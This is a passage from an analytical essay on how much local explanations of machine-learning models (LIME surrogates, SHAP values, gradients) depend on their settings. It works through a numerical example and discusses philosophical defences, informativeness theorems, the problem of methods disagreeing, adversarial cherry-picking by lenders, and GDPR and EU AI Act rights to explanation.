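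A weaker condition also helps. If the slope of f in x1 stays between m and M throughout a region, then the least-squares coefficient of x1 also lies between m and M for any neighbourhood inside that region in which x1 is independent of the other features. This is because f − m·x1 never falls as x1 rises, so its covariance with x1 can't be negative, and the same reasoning applies to M·x1 − f. In the running example, the slope lies between −3 and −2.25 while x1 is between −0.5 and 0.5. Two analysts who both stay within that range can use kernels of different shapes and widths and still agree that x1 lowers the output by between 2.25 and 3 per unit.

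This is an answer to the charge that explanations are arbitrary, and an analyst who can prove such a bound should use it. But the proof depends on a region that somebody chose. Extending that region to 2 in each direction widens the bounds to −3 and +9, which no longer determine the sign.

Agreement between settings doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. For f = x1² at the origin, the best coefficient of x1 is zero at every width, for both squared and absolute error, as long as the neighbourhood is symmetric around the origin. A reader who sees no linear effect under any of these settings could easily conclude that x1 doesn't matter, although it is the only feature the model uses. The problem is that all these settings use linear surrogates.

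### Is this true of every statistic?

Other summaries also involve choices that mathematics alone cannot settle. The mean and median of a country's incomes can differ widely, and no theorem decides which to report, but this does not make income statistics arbitrary. A coefficient that depends on the kernel width can still be perfectly accurate for that width, just as a mean is accurate even though the median is lower.

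Mathematics alone cannot settle the choice of settings, just as it cannot settle whether to summarize incomes by the mean or the median. A tax authority estimating revenue from a flat tax needs the mean, since multiplying it by the number of taxpayers gives total income. Someone who wants to know whether a household is in the richer half needs the median. In both cases the choice depends on the purpose, and mathematics shows which statistic serves it.

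With local explanations, unlike with incomes, the analyst must also choose the population. Two statisticians asked what households in France earn may disagree about whether to report the mean or the median, but they are summarising the same households. The question "Why did the model give this output?" is about a single input, so the analyst has to supply other cases before there is anything to average. In the running example, that decision alone can change the coefficient of x1 from −2.25 to +9.

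## Is a local explanation an objective fact about the model?

With a Gaussian neighbourhood of width 1.2, squared error and no penalty, the best linear fit to the running example gives x1 a coefficient of +1.32. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number, so in that sense the result is as objective as the fact that f(1, 0) = −2. The claim "x1 raises the output" is different because it omits these settings. It is consistent with the coefficient at a width of 1.2 but conflicts with the one at 0.5.

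"The share price is up" is neither true nor false until someone supplies a starting date. A price can be up since yesterday and down since January, and neither comparison is a matter of opinion. "x1 raised the prediction" likewise needs a comparison, since having x1 at 0 raises the output compared with having it at 1 and lowers it compared with having it at 2. In conversation, context often supplies the comparison. A LIME display shows a signed coefficient without the kernel width, so readers have to supply the comparison themselves and may choose different ones.

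### Which conclusions survive without the settings

Under supervaluation, a rule from the philosophy of vague language, a sentence counts as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. To apply the rule to a local explanation, an analyst lists the settings that suit the question and checks whether they all give the same answer.

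Suppose the question concerns changes in x1 of somewhat less than 1, and the analyst considers a width of 0.8 suitable but has no reason to prefer one shape of neighbourhood or one loss. The coefficients of x1 are then:

| Neighbourhood | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.08 | −2.11 |
| Uniform | −1.85 | −2.04 |

All four are negative, and they stay negative at every smaller width, so the analyst can tell anyone asking that question that "x1 lowers the output" without mentioning the shape or the loss. To say "x1 lowers the output by 2 per unit", the analyst must still state both. If the question allows widths from 0.5 to 2, even the direction is unsettled. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to draw up the list and defend it.

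A few inferences hold without such a list if the surrogate is a least-squares fit that uses the raw features, x1 is independent of the other features in the weighted neighbourhood, and the coefficient is clearly larger than the sampling noise.

| What the analyst finds | Conclusion about f | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero coefficient for x1 | f uses x1 | Yes |
| A coefficient of zero | f doesn't use x1 | No, as the running example shows at s = 1 |
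| A negative coefficient | Raising x1 lowers the output somewhere | Yes |
| A negative coefficient | Raising x1 lowers the output at this input | No, f may rise near the input and fall farther out |
| Opposite signs at two widths | The effect of x1 changes direction | Yes |

By the earlier covariance argument, the coefficient can't be negative if f never falls as x1 increases, which gives the third row. Applying the argument in both directions gives the last row. The coefficients −2.25 at s = 0.5 and +1.32 at s = 1.2 are therefore compatible, and together they prove that, as x1 increases, f falls in some places and rises in others, which neither proves alone.

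The conditions matter because, when features are correlated, the surrogate can give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that f ignores, as it did with the declared household total. With bins and weights based on true distances, even a linear model's coefficient can have the wrong sign, so a negative coefficient no longer proves that the output falls anywhere.

### Inaccuracy is a separate fault

The best-known philosophical dispute about these methods concerns accuracy. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". Rudin argues that a simple surrogate with perfect fidelity could replace the black box, so if the black box is still needed, the surrogate must get some outputs wrong. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black-box models.

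The criticism is correct if the surrogate is meant to be a copy of f. But it can still be exactly true that a particular surrogate is the best linear fit at a stated width, even if the fit is poor.

Inaccuracy is also a different fault from dependence on settings, because each can occur without the other. For the linear model 3x1 − 2x2 at x1 = −1 and x2 = 4, a surrogate that uses the raw feature values gives x1 a coefficient of 3, while one that uses zeros and ones to record which features are present gives it −3. Both surrogates have zero error. For f = x1² at the origin, the settings considered earlier all give a coefficient of zero, but the surrogate captures none of the model's variation.

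Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read. This removes the inaccuracy, but a local explanation of a readable model can still depend on the choice of neighbourhood. Anyone can read the model in the running example, and its coefficient still changes sign with the width. However, the reader no longer needs the coefficient, because the formula shows where the output falls and where it rises. The remedy works as long as the formula is short enough to take in. Someone faced with a readable tree of several hundred questions may well ask for a local summary, and would then have to choose a neighbourhood again.

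### Surrogates as idealisations

Many useful scientific models are known to be false. Gas molecules interact, for example, but the ideal gas law ignores this. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and leaving them out makes that relation easier to see. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

Will Fleisher used this idea in 2022 to defend methods such as LIME. In Sullivan's summary of the defence, these methods simplify the model, identify the features that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern behind the decision. On this view, an inaccurate surrogate can still help someone understand the model, just as the gas law helps people understand gases.

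This is a good answer to the charge of inaccuracy for at least some surrogates. An idealisation is supposed to leave out only what doesn't matter. In the running example at s = 0.1, the best linear surrogate leaves out less than 0.01% of the variance in f, so calling the omission harmless seems fair. But at s = 2 it leaves out 54%, and at s = 1 it leaves out most of what matters, because it gives x1 no effect although x1 accounts for six sevenths of the variance.

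The defence is weaker when applied to dependence on settings. Physicists know the conditions under which the gas law works and use other equations at high pressure. A coefficient reported without its kernel width is like the gas law stated without those conditions. Reporting the width would make the two cases more alike, but the user still wouldn't know which of the model's many patterns to focus on.

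Sullivan accepts that an idealisation can be false and still succeed, and asks how to tell a successful one from a deceptive one. The warning example is a Dutch pollution model. To save computation, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The institute later dropped the assumption because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. The parallel with a kernel is close, since here too how much was attributed to each source depended on a cut-off distance.

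Sullivan's framework begins with the purpose of the explanation. The analyst then identifies what kind of idealisation would serve that purpose, states the standards it has to meet and turns them into a test. The last step is to check that users understand what they have received. Sullivan applies this to LIME and SHAP on the working assumption that they aim at "minimalist" idealisation, which may distort only what makes no difference. Among the possible tests are these:

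- The surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input.
- Removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged.

Sullivan cites a comparison of methods' agreement with the model, in which the best feature-importance method approached 85% and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan knows of no experiment that runs the removal test, but points to attacks that hid a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Sullivan concludes that idealisation failure is common.

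Both tests also require the analyst to make choices. No linear surrogate matches a non-linear f on every input, so in practice the analyst has to relax the first test to agreement on most inputs, which requires choosing a distribution of inputs. The second test requires a rule for removing a feature. At s = 1, the surrogate for the running example is x2, so it treats x1 as irrelevant. At the origin, this surrogate passes if removing x1 means setting it to 0, because the output of f stays the same, but fails if it means setting x1 to 1, because the output falls by 2.

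The framework can still handle this because it starts from a purpose, and a purpose can supply the missing settings if it is specific enough. Sullivan notes that fine-grained aims are more useful than broad ones. In the running example, the engineer's question about measurement errors gives a reason to prefer a width of 0.5 to a width of 2, which the broader aim of "understanding the model" does not.

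Sullivan also suggests using several imperfect explanations together, much as chemists use two models of molecular bonds whose assumptions conflict. This works well when explanations depend on the settings. A user who sees both coefficients with their widths, −2.25 at s = 0.5 and +9 at s = 2, learns that the effect of x1 changes direction. Sullivan warns that such a collection needs a rule for combining the explanations. Averaging would be a bad rule here, because the average of the two coefficients, about +3.4, is the correct coefficient for a width of 1.46, which neither user asked about.

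### Explanations relative to a question

Among philosophers, David Watson comes closest to treating dependence on settings as a problem in its own right. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), he argues that explanations of algorithms must be causal, pragmatic and severely tested. Under the heading "How Local is 'Local'?", he reproduces an illustration showing that linear explanations of one function at a single point can be very different depending on the range they cover.

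Watson also finds the demand for fidelity ambiguous, since it could mean fidelity to the model or to the system that the model describes. The earlier models f and h agree on every real case and differ elsewhere. An auditor checking how the software treats x1 therefore needs a different explanation for each, while a scientist using the software to learn about real cases can ignore the difference. Knowing which of them the explanation is for helps to decide how to sample, but the auditor still has to choose a kernel width.

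Severe testing means putting a claim through a test that would probably expose it if it were false. This doesn't help to choose between "−2.25 at s = 0.5" and "+9 at s = 2", because both claims state their settings and would pass any test, however severe. It does help with a claim that omits its settings, such as "x1 lowers the output", which would fail as soon as the tester tried a width of 2. A test of such a claim should therefore include other widths, not just repeated runs at the same one.

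Watson proposes an "explanation game", in which players work together to find the best answer to a question by gradually refining it. Alice, the player who asks the question, sets upper limits on the error, complexity and irrelevance she will accept in an explanation. More than one explanation may meet these limits. In the running example, if Alice cares about changes of around half a unit and accepts any width from 0.4 to 0.6, the coefficient of x1 lies between −2.52 and −1.92. She can learn that x1 lowers the output without choosing a single value.

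The thesis applies this idea to Shapley values with two imaginary people, Bert and Ernie, who have identical records in a diabetes dataset. Bert wants to reduce his risk without eating fewer carbohydrates, and Ernie wants to reduce his without eating less fat. Watson computes each man's Shapley values relative to the part of the data relevant to his aim. Two people with the same input to the same model can therefore need different explanations.

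Of the philosophical positions, this one responds most directly to dependence on settings, because it makes the purpose an input to the explanation. It still doesn't provide a fact that holds without any settings. Watson considers the objection that pragmatism and pluralism together lead to "relativist anarchy". The running example suggests they needn't. The engineer with the measurement errors is free to choose the question, but for that question −2.25 is the right coefficient and +9 is wrong. A harder problem is that many people who ask why a model produced an output have no worked-out purpose to supply.

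In a related proposal, Andrés Páez called in 2019 for a "pragmatic turn" in the field, which would judge explanations by what people come to understand from them. By that standard, an explanation can succeed without being unique. For example, someone told that the output falls as x1 rises from −1 to 1, and rises outside that range, can roughly predict what happens when x1 rises to 3 without knowing which kernel width is correct. They couldn't predict this from the coefficient of −2.25 alone. The standard therefore favours explanations that show how the effect varies over those that report one number. It addresses the worry about dependence by changing the goal from finding a unique explanation to helping people understand the model.

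Some recent defenders of these methods make more modest claims for them. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg proposed in 2025 to rethink explainable machine learning as applied statistics. On this view, a surrogate's coefficient is a summary statistic, as the earlier comparison with average incomes suggests. Such a summary is objective, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about how the model behaves, even when it is true.

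### When an explanation adds nothing to the prediction

Günther and colleagues give a precise meaning to that last possibility. They begin with F, the set of all models that the user considers possible, such as every decision tree. Learning the prediction at an input x0 narrows the set, and learning the explanation may narrow it further:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x0) = f(x0)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the explanation at x0 is also the same.

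Now we draw some test inputs at random and list every combination of outputs that the models in F_predict could produce on them. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the models in F_explain can't produce all of these combinations. Otherwise, it is uninformative. For example, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but uninformative.

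The definition in the paper's November 2026 version replaces an earlier one based on how well a set of models can fit random labels. The new definition is easier to satisfy, which makes the negative results stronger.

Their main theorem about gradients says that a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that f is differentiable. The running example shows how the proof works. Its output at the origin is 0, and its slopes there are −3 in x1 and 1 in x2. Suppose a user who has been told all this wonders whether the model might in fact behave like g = 3x1 + x2, which rises with x1. The gradient rules out g itself, but it doesn't rule out

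g* = 3x1 + x2 − (1/k)·sin(6k·x1)·φ(x1, x2),

where φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at the origin and falls to 0 before reaching the nearest test input.

1. At every test input φ is 0, so g* has the same output as g.
2. At the origin the sine is 0, so g* has the same output as f.
3. The slope of the sine term at the origin is −6, so the slope of g* in x1 is 3 − 6 = −3, the same as f's.

The user therefore can't distinguish f from a model that matches g on every test input. With k = 1,000, the added wiggle is at most 0.001 high. The same trick works for any g with the right output at the origin and for any finite set of test inputs, because a random sample almost never includes the origin.

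Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help, since a slope can stay small and still turn round very quickly. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast the slope changes. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, then

|f(x) − f(x0) − gradient · (x − x0)| ≤ (β/2) × (distance from x0)².

In the running example, the slope changes by at most 6 per unit while x1 is between −1 and 1. A user who knows this can work out that f(0.5, 0) lies between −2.25 and −0.75 (the true value is −1.375), and that any increase in x1 of less than 1 lowers the output.

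But "informative" is a low standard. If the user knew only that β was at most 6,000, the gradient would still count as informative, even though it would guarantee a fall in the output only for increases in x1 below 0.001.

Similar results hold for other kinds of explanation. In the table below, a counterfactual explanation is an input that the model classifies differently from the input being explained.

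| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor rule with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
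| Anchor rule with 100% precision | – | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | A tree or a continuous function, even without further limits |

The perfect anchor and the nearest counterfactual do well because each guarantees the model's decision throughout a region. In practice, though, software has to search for counterfactuals, and the one it returns may not be the nearest.

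Most surprisingly, SHAP values remain uninformative even when the model is a sum of trees that each use one feature, although for such models they give exactly what each feature contributes compared with its average. If the trees can be arbitrarily deep, a feature's contribution at one value implies nothing about its contribution at the next. Günther and colleagues prove that the results for models without complexity limits still hold when the user sees explanations for any finite number of inputs.

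These theorems concern only what a user can conclude with certainty, so they treat every model in F as possible and none as more likely than another. A user who thinks that sharp fluctuations next to the input are improbable may still reasonably treat a slope of −3 as evidence that the output will fall. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future work. They still consider explanations helpful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, and limit their concern to cases where people need to rely on the conclusion.

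### Do the theorems apply to surrogates?

Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of the gradient and say that many of their negative results extend to any explanation derived from the gradient alone. A surrogate with a positive width isn't derived from the gradient alone, because its coefficients depend on outputs throughout the neighbourhood. The wiggle in g* barely affects these coefficients. At s = 0.5, the least-squares coefficient of x1 is within 0.002 of 3 for g* and is −2.25 for f, so a user who knows the coefficient can tell the two models apart.

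If the user knows only that f is differentiable, a different construction shows that the test outputs don't determine the surrogate. We can start with any g and add tall, narrow spikes in the gaps between the test inputs. Three suitably placed spikes are enough to give the surrogate's intercept and both coefficients any values without changing any test output.

This construction fails if the user also knows a limit on how steep f can be, because the spikes then can't be tall. On a bounded region, a large enough set of test inputs then determines the averages used to compute the coefficients. A least-squares surrogate with a fixed positive width is therefore informative under this assumption, but the gradient still isn't. This counts against treating zero width as the natural choice. Although the gradient avoids several arbitrary settings, it can be reversed by a change to the model that is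 too small to matter anywhere else.

Being uninformative is therefore a different problem from depending on settings. The gradient involves no choice of kernel width, kernel shape or loss, so two analysts who use the same features will always agree on it, yet it can leave every pattern of test outputs possible. A surrogate's coefficient can rule out some patterns, even though it changes with the kernel width. Stating the settings in full solves the problem of dependence but does not make an explanation more informative.

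Even an informative explanation may not answer the question that the user cares about. Compare the running example with

3x1 − 7x1³ + x2.

At s = 0.5, with squared error and no penalty, both models have the same best linear surrogate, −2.25·x1 + x2, and both return 0 at the origin. A user who knows all the settings cannot tell from the surrogate which model is in use. But raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 1.375 in the running example and raises it by 0.625 in the other model.

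More information about the fit would help. R² is 0.94 for the running example and 0.25 for its rival, so although a fidelity score can't be used to choose the width, it can show that a surrogate at a given width is a poor guide. It can't rule out a narrow spike exactly where the user wants to move, because such a spike hardly changes an average.

Günther and colleagues propose a stronger addition: reporting a radius within which the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate. For the running example at the origin, a radius of 1 and a rate of 6 would satisfy this and give the user the bounds calculated above. Such a rate is hard to find for a real model. An analyst who can only query f cannot establish one with any number of queries, because a wiggle like the one in g* could lie between the points they have tried. The guarantee has to come from knowledge of how the model is built.

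## What follows for reporting explanations and relying on them in disputes?

Data scientists who run several explanation methods on the same prediction often get contradictory answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. Almost none compared the numerical values, which they knew were on different scales. One data scientist had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial.

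Krishna and colleagues then measured how much LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods disagreed with one another. They took enough samples for each explanation to stabilize, so sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that records seven features of criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.

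Vanilla Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. Han and colleagues later explained this split by showing that the first pair gives weights and the second gives weights times inputs. Much of the disagreement therefore came from methods that measure different things. The choice of features also mattered. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which used the same segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001.

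In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general standing, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because someone who always prefers the expected explanation will rarely discover that a model works in an unexpected way.

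Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure appears to come from the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method and two used a measure such as fidelity. That sample is too small to give a precise rate. The study also compares different methods, so it doesn't measure how often two settings of the same method disagree.

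### A procedure for reporting

None of the strategies that Krishna and colleagues describe starts from what the explanation is for. A procedure that does could have five steps:

1. State the question, including how large a change in the features the user has in mind.
2. Derive the neighbourhood and the features from the question.
3. Publish all the settings.
4. Vary the settings that the question leaves open, over a range chosen and justified beforehand, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.
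5. Report only the conclusions that hold throughout the range.

The third step covers more than the kernel width. Another analyst also needs the sampling distribution and its centre, the distance, the formula for the weights, the loss, the output scale, any penalty or cap, the number of points and the software version. The formula is necessary because the same width gives different weights in LIME's paper and in its code. If the original analyst also publishes the sampled points and the model's outputs, others can refit the surrogate with another kernel or loss without querying the model again, although a much narrower kernel may leave too few points with appreciable weight.

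Suppose a user of the model in the running example wants to know how the output responds when the features change by half a unit to two units. The analyst translates this into widths from 0.5 to 2. The question gives no reason to prefer a Gaussian neighbourhood to a uniform one, or squared error to absolute error, so the analyst tries all four combinations, using the raw features with no cap or penalty.

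| Neighbourhood and loss | x1 at s = 0.5 | x1 at s = 1 | x1 at s = 2 | x2 at every width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, squared error | −2.25 | 0 | +9 | +1 |
| Gaussian, absolute error | −2.65 | −1.61 | +2.55 | +1 |
| Uniform, squared error | −2.55 | −1.20 | +4.20 | +1 |
| Uniform, absolute error | −2.63 | −1.50 | +3.00 | +1 |

The sign for x1 isn't the same under every choice of kernel width, kernel shape and loss, so the analyst shouldn't report one. A few of the model's own outputs would be more useful to the user. With x2 at 0, the output is 0 when x1 is 0, −2 when x1 is 1, and +2 when x1 is 2. Raising x2 by one unit raises the output by one, whatever the width, shape or loss.

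Limiting the surrogate to one feature would hide this result at most of these widths, because the surrogate would use x1 instead of x2, even though the effect of x2 is no less certain there.

Bins would distort the explanation more. If the training values of x2 follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, LIME's default bins have an edge at 0, which is the input's value of x2. The coefficient of x2 is then about +0.43 if the software puts 0 in the upper bin and about −0.43 if it puts 0 in the lower one. Both coefficients measure the difference between one bin and the other three, but the user asked what happens when x2 changes. The analyst therefore rules out bins in the second step of the procedure, before varying anything.

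Which conclusions hold under all four combinations depends on the range of widths. At widths up to 0.8, as shown earlier, all four agree that x1 lowers the output, so a user who cares only about smaller changes gets a direction for x1. But someone could narrow the range until a firm answer appears, or discredit an explanation by widening the range until no conclusion holds. The analyst should therefore write down the range, with reasons, before seeing any coefficients. Reporting R² at each width also helps readers see how much of the model's behaviour the surrogates miss.

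### Combining many surrogates

Some methods summarise a large set of surrogates in a few numbers. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) run LIME many times on one prediction, each time with a different random sample and with outputs from randomly chosen members of a group of five neural networks trained for the same task. They then rank the features by coefficient in each resulting surrogate. A score called ordinal consensus measures how consistent each feature's rank is across the surrogates. A score near 1 means that the ranks agree, near 0.5 that they are spread evenly, and near 0 that they are split between the top and the bottom.

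In Schulz and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, agreement rose when each surrogate was trained on more altered images, but not when more surrogates were added. Sampling noise behaves this way, and the score is a good way to show a user how much of it remains. But they hold the implementation of LIME and the form of the surrogate fixed, so their score, like the stability scores discussed earlier, doesn't measure the effect of changing the kernel width.

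An analyst could extend the method by including surrogates fitted at different widths, but the majority would then depend on which widths the analyst chose. In the running example, with a Gaussian neighbourhood and squared error, x1 has a larger coefficient than x2 at widths above 1.15. With widths spaced evenly from 0.5 to 2, x1 comes first in 56% of the surrogates. If each width is instead a fixed percentage larger than the last, over the same range, x1 comes first in only 40%. Changing the range also changes the result, since every surrogate puts x2 first at widths from 0.5 to 1.1 and x1 first at widths from 1.2 to 2.

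Someone must still choose the range and spacing of the widths, and the summary makes that choice harder to see. Ranks also leave out the signs of the coefficients. Between widths of 0.5 and 1.1, x1 always ranks second, although its coefficient goes from −2.25 to +0.63. A table or plot of the coefficients against the width would show the user where the sign changes.

### When one side picks the settings

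All this assumes an analyst who wants the user to be well informed. A bank that has refused someone a loan may prefer an explanation that nobody can challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones like this. They argue that explanations computed after the decision are unsuitable in adversarial situations, because the provider can pick a convenient one from many plausible explanations without falsifying anything.

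The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and often the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show how much explanations can vary with these choices. For one person and one model of income, SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first feature, while another method, DiCE, gave the most to the ninth. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but the SHAP explanations of a shared prediction could differ considerably between the models.

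A lender that used the running example could truthfully report a coefficient of −2.25 or +9 for x1, whichever suited it. Publishing the settings would reveal the choice, but not the alternatives the lender tried and discarded. A regulator could remove this freedom by prescribing the settings, and Bordt and colleagues accept that good defaults may exist in some cases, but the lender would still choose the model.

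Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) study that remaining freedom in *X-Hacking*. Several models can be about equally accurate on the same data but have different explanations, so an analyst can search for an accurate model with a convenient explanation and report only that one. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only the ones with significant results. How easy it is to find such a model depends on the data. In tests on 23 datasets, they started from a standard model and looked for more accurate ones. For about a third of the datasets, they found none in which the original top feature dropped out of the top three. For a similar share, it dropped out in almost all of the more accurate models.

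A lender would have to do this before putting the model into use, so it couldn't honestly pick a new model later to justify one refusal. But it could still adopt a model whose explanations tend to play down a sensitive feature. To expose that, it would have to disclose which other models it considered and how their explanations differed, as well as the settings of the explanation method.

Bordt and colleagues also consider an outside examiner, who must query the model to confirm that the lender's explanations have anything to do with it. With that access, the examiner can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data, and no longer needs the lender's explanations. This is a strong argument against relying on those explanations, but a weaker one against surrogates in general, because an examiner faced with hundreds of features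 needs some way to decide what to test. Bordt and colleagues allow that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs them.

### What can overturn a decision

The person who received the decision usually can't query the model and has only the explanation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what such a person can prove with it. In their example, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval, although the applicant expects the opposite. They prove that if the applicant's expectation is correct, the model must be inaccurate somewhere in the neighbourhood. The theorem assumes that LIME samples the features independently from a bounded region and that the surrogate's error is small enough. (For an exact least-squares surrogate with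 an intercept, the earlier covariance argument gives the same conclusion without a limit on the error.)

An error somewhere near the applicant is weak grounds for an appeal, since most models make some errors and this one may still be right about the applicant. The settings also determine how far from the applicant the error can be. Suppose an applicant at the origin of the running example knows that the correct output falls as x1 rises. A uniform neighbourhood with s = 1.55 gives x1 a coefficient of +1.32, which conflicts with what the applicant knows. But the model's output does fall as x1 rises between −1 and 1. The conflict comes from points farther out, up to 2.7 from the applicant.

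Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself:

- **Conflicting predictions from equally good models.** If 20 models from the same training process split 14 to 6 on an applicant, at least six of them are wrong, whichever decision is correct.
- **Incorrect data.** An applicant may show that the lender's records contain a mistake and that the model would have approved the corrected application.
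- **Evidence the model never used.** A student whom a school accuses of cheating could produce drafts and a version history.

The first kind is weaker than the other two, because it shows that the process is unreliable for this applicant but not that the decision was wrong. Still, none of the three depends on a kernel, a loss or a complexity measure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise argues that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic, where a surrogate of the model couldn't reveal it.

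Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, such as a complaint that a lender's model uses a protected characteristic. A surrogate's non-zero coefficient can sometimes prove that the model uses such a feature. But if changing only that feature changes the output, that proves it without anyone having to choose a loss, proximity kernel or complexity measure.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, make the legal case against these explanations, objecting that they are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. They observe that mathematics does not uniquely determine the loss, the complexity measure or the kernel. They also argue that people who review a decision need the reasons that actually produced it, and they call algorithms like LIME "insincere-by-design" because such algorithms fit a second model to imitate the first.

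Publishing the settings partly answers the objection about uniqueness, because anyone can then check the coefficient. It doesn't answer the objection about sincerity, because even though the coefficient of x1 in the running example is −2.25 at s = 0.5, the model didn't use that coefficient to compute its output. Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read directly, and accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

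### What European law asks for

The leading European judgment concerns a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused it to a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy, although the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to an explanation, which must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data so that they can contest the decision.

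The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The judges ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. They suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

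The judgment doesn't discuss explanation methods or require anyone to disclose their settings, but its wording still matters for them. A surrogate fitted after a decision played no part in it, so the surrogate's coefficients alone may not count as the procedure "actually applied". The explanation the judges suggested needs only the model's outputs for changed data, with no kernel or loss, although someone must still choose which changes to report. A bare list of settings would probably be inadequate for the same reason as a formula. A company that relied on a surrogate would do better to say in plain words which cases it compared with the customer's.

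Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly, as arguably entitling people to see their data, query the model with other values, learn about conflicting predictions and submit further evidence. The judgment confirms that people can check their own data, and its suggestion about changed data resembles such a query, but it doesn't mention comparisons between several models.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right against the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision. A person significantly affected by the decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation if the system counts as high-risk, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* sets out. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the procedure and the main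 elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to disclose a kernel, a loss or any other setting either.

It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

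SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

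### Debugging and exploration

The case against using these explanations in disputes doesn't apply to a developer looking for faults. Bordt and colleagues consider them useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where everyone involved wants to understand the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

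A developer can treat an explanation as a lead and test it. The printed codes in Telnoff and colleagues' explanations are one valuable lead. A false lead wastes some of the developer's time, but a misleading explanation may deprive a loan applicant of the chance to appeal.

Dependence on the settings can help, because different settings may reveal different faults. A developer can see from coefficients with opposite signs that the output changes direction in x1. Querying the model at a few values of x1 between 0 and 2 will then show that the output falls until x1 is about 1 and rises after that.
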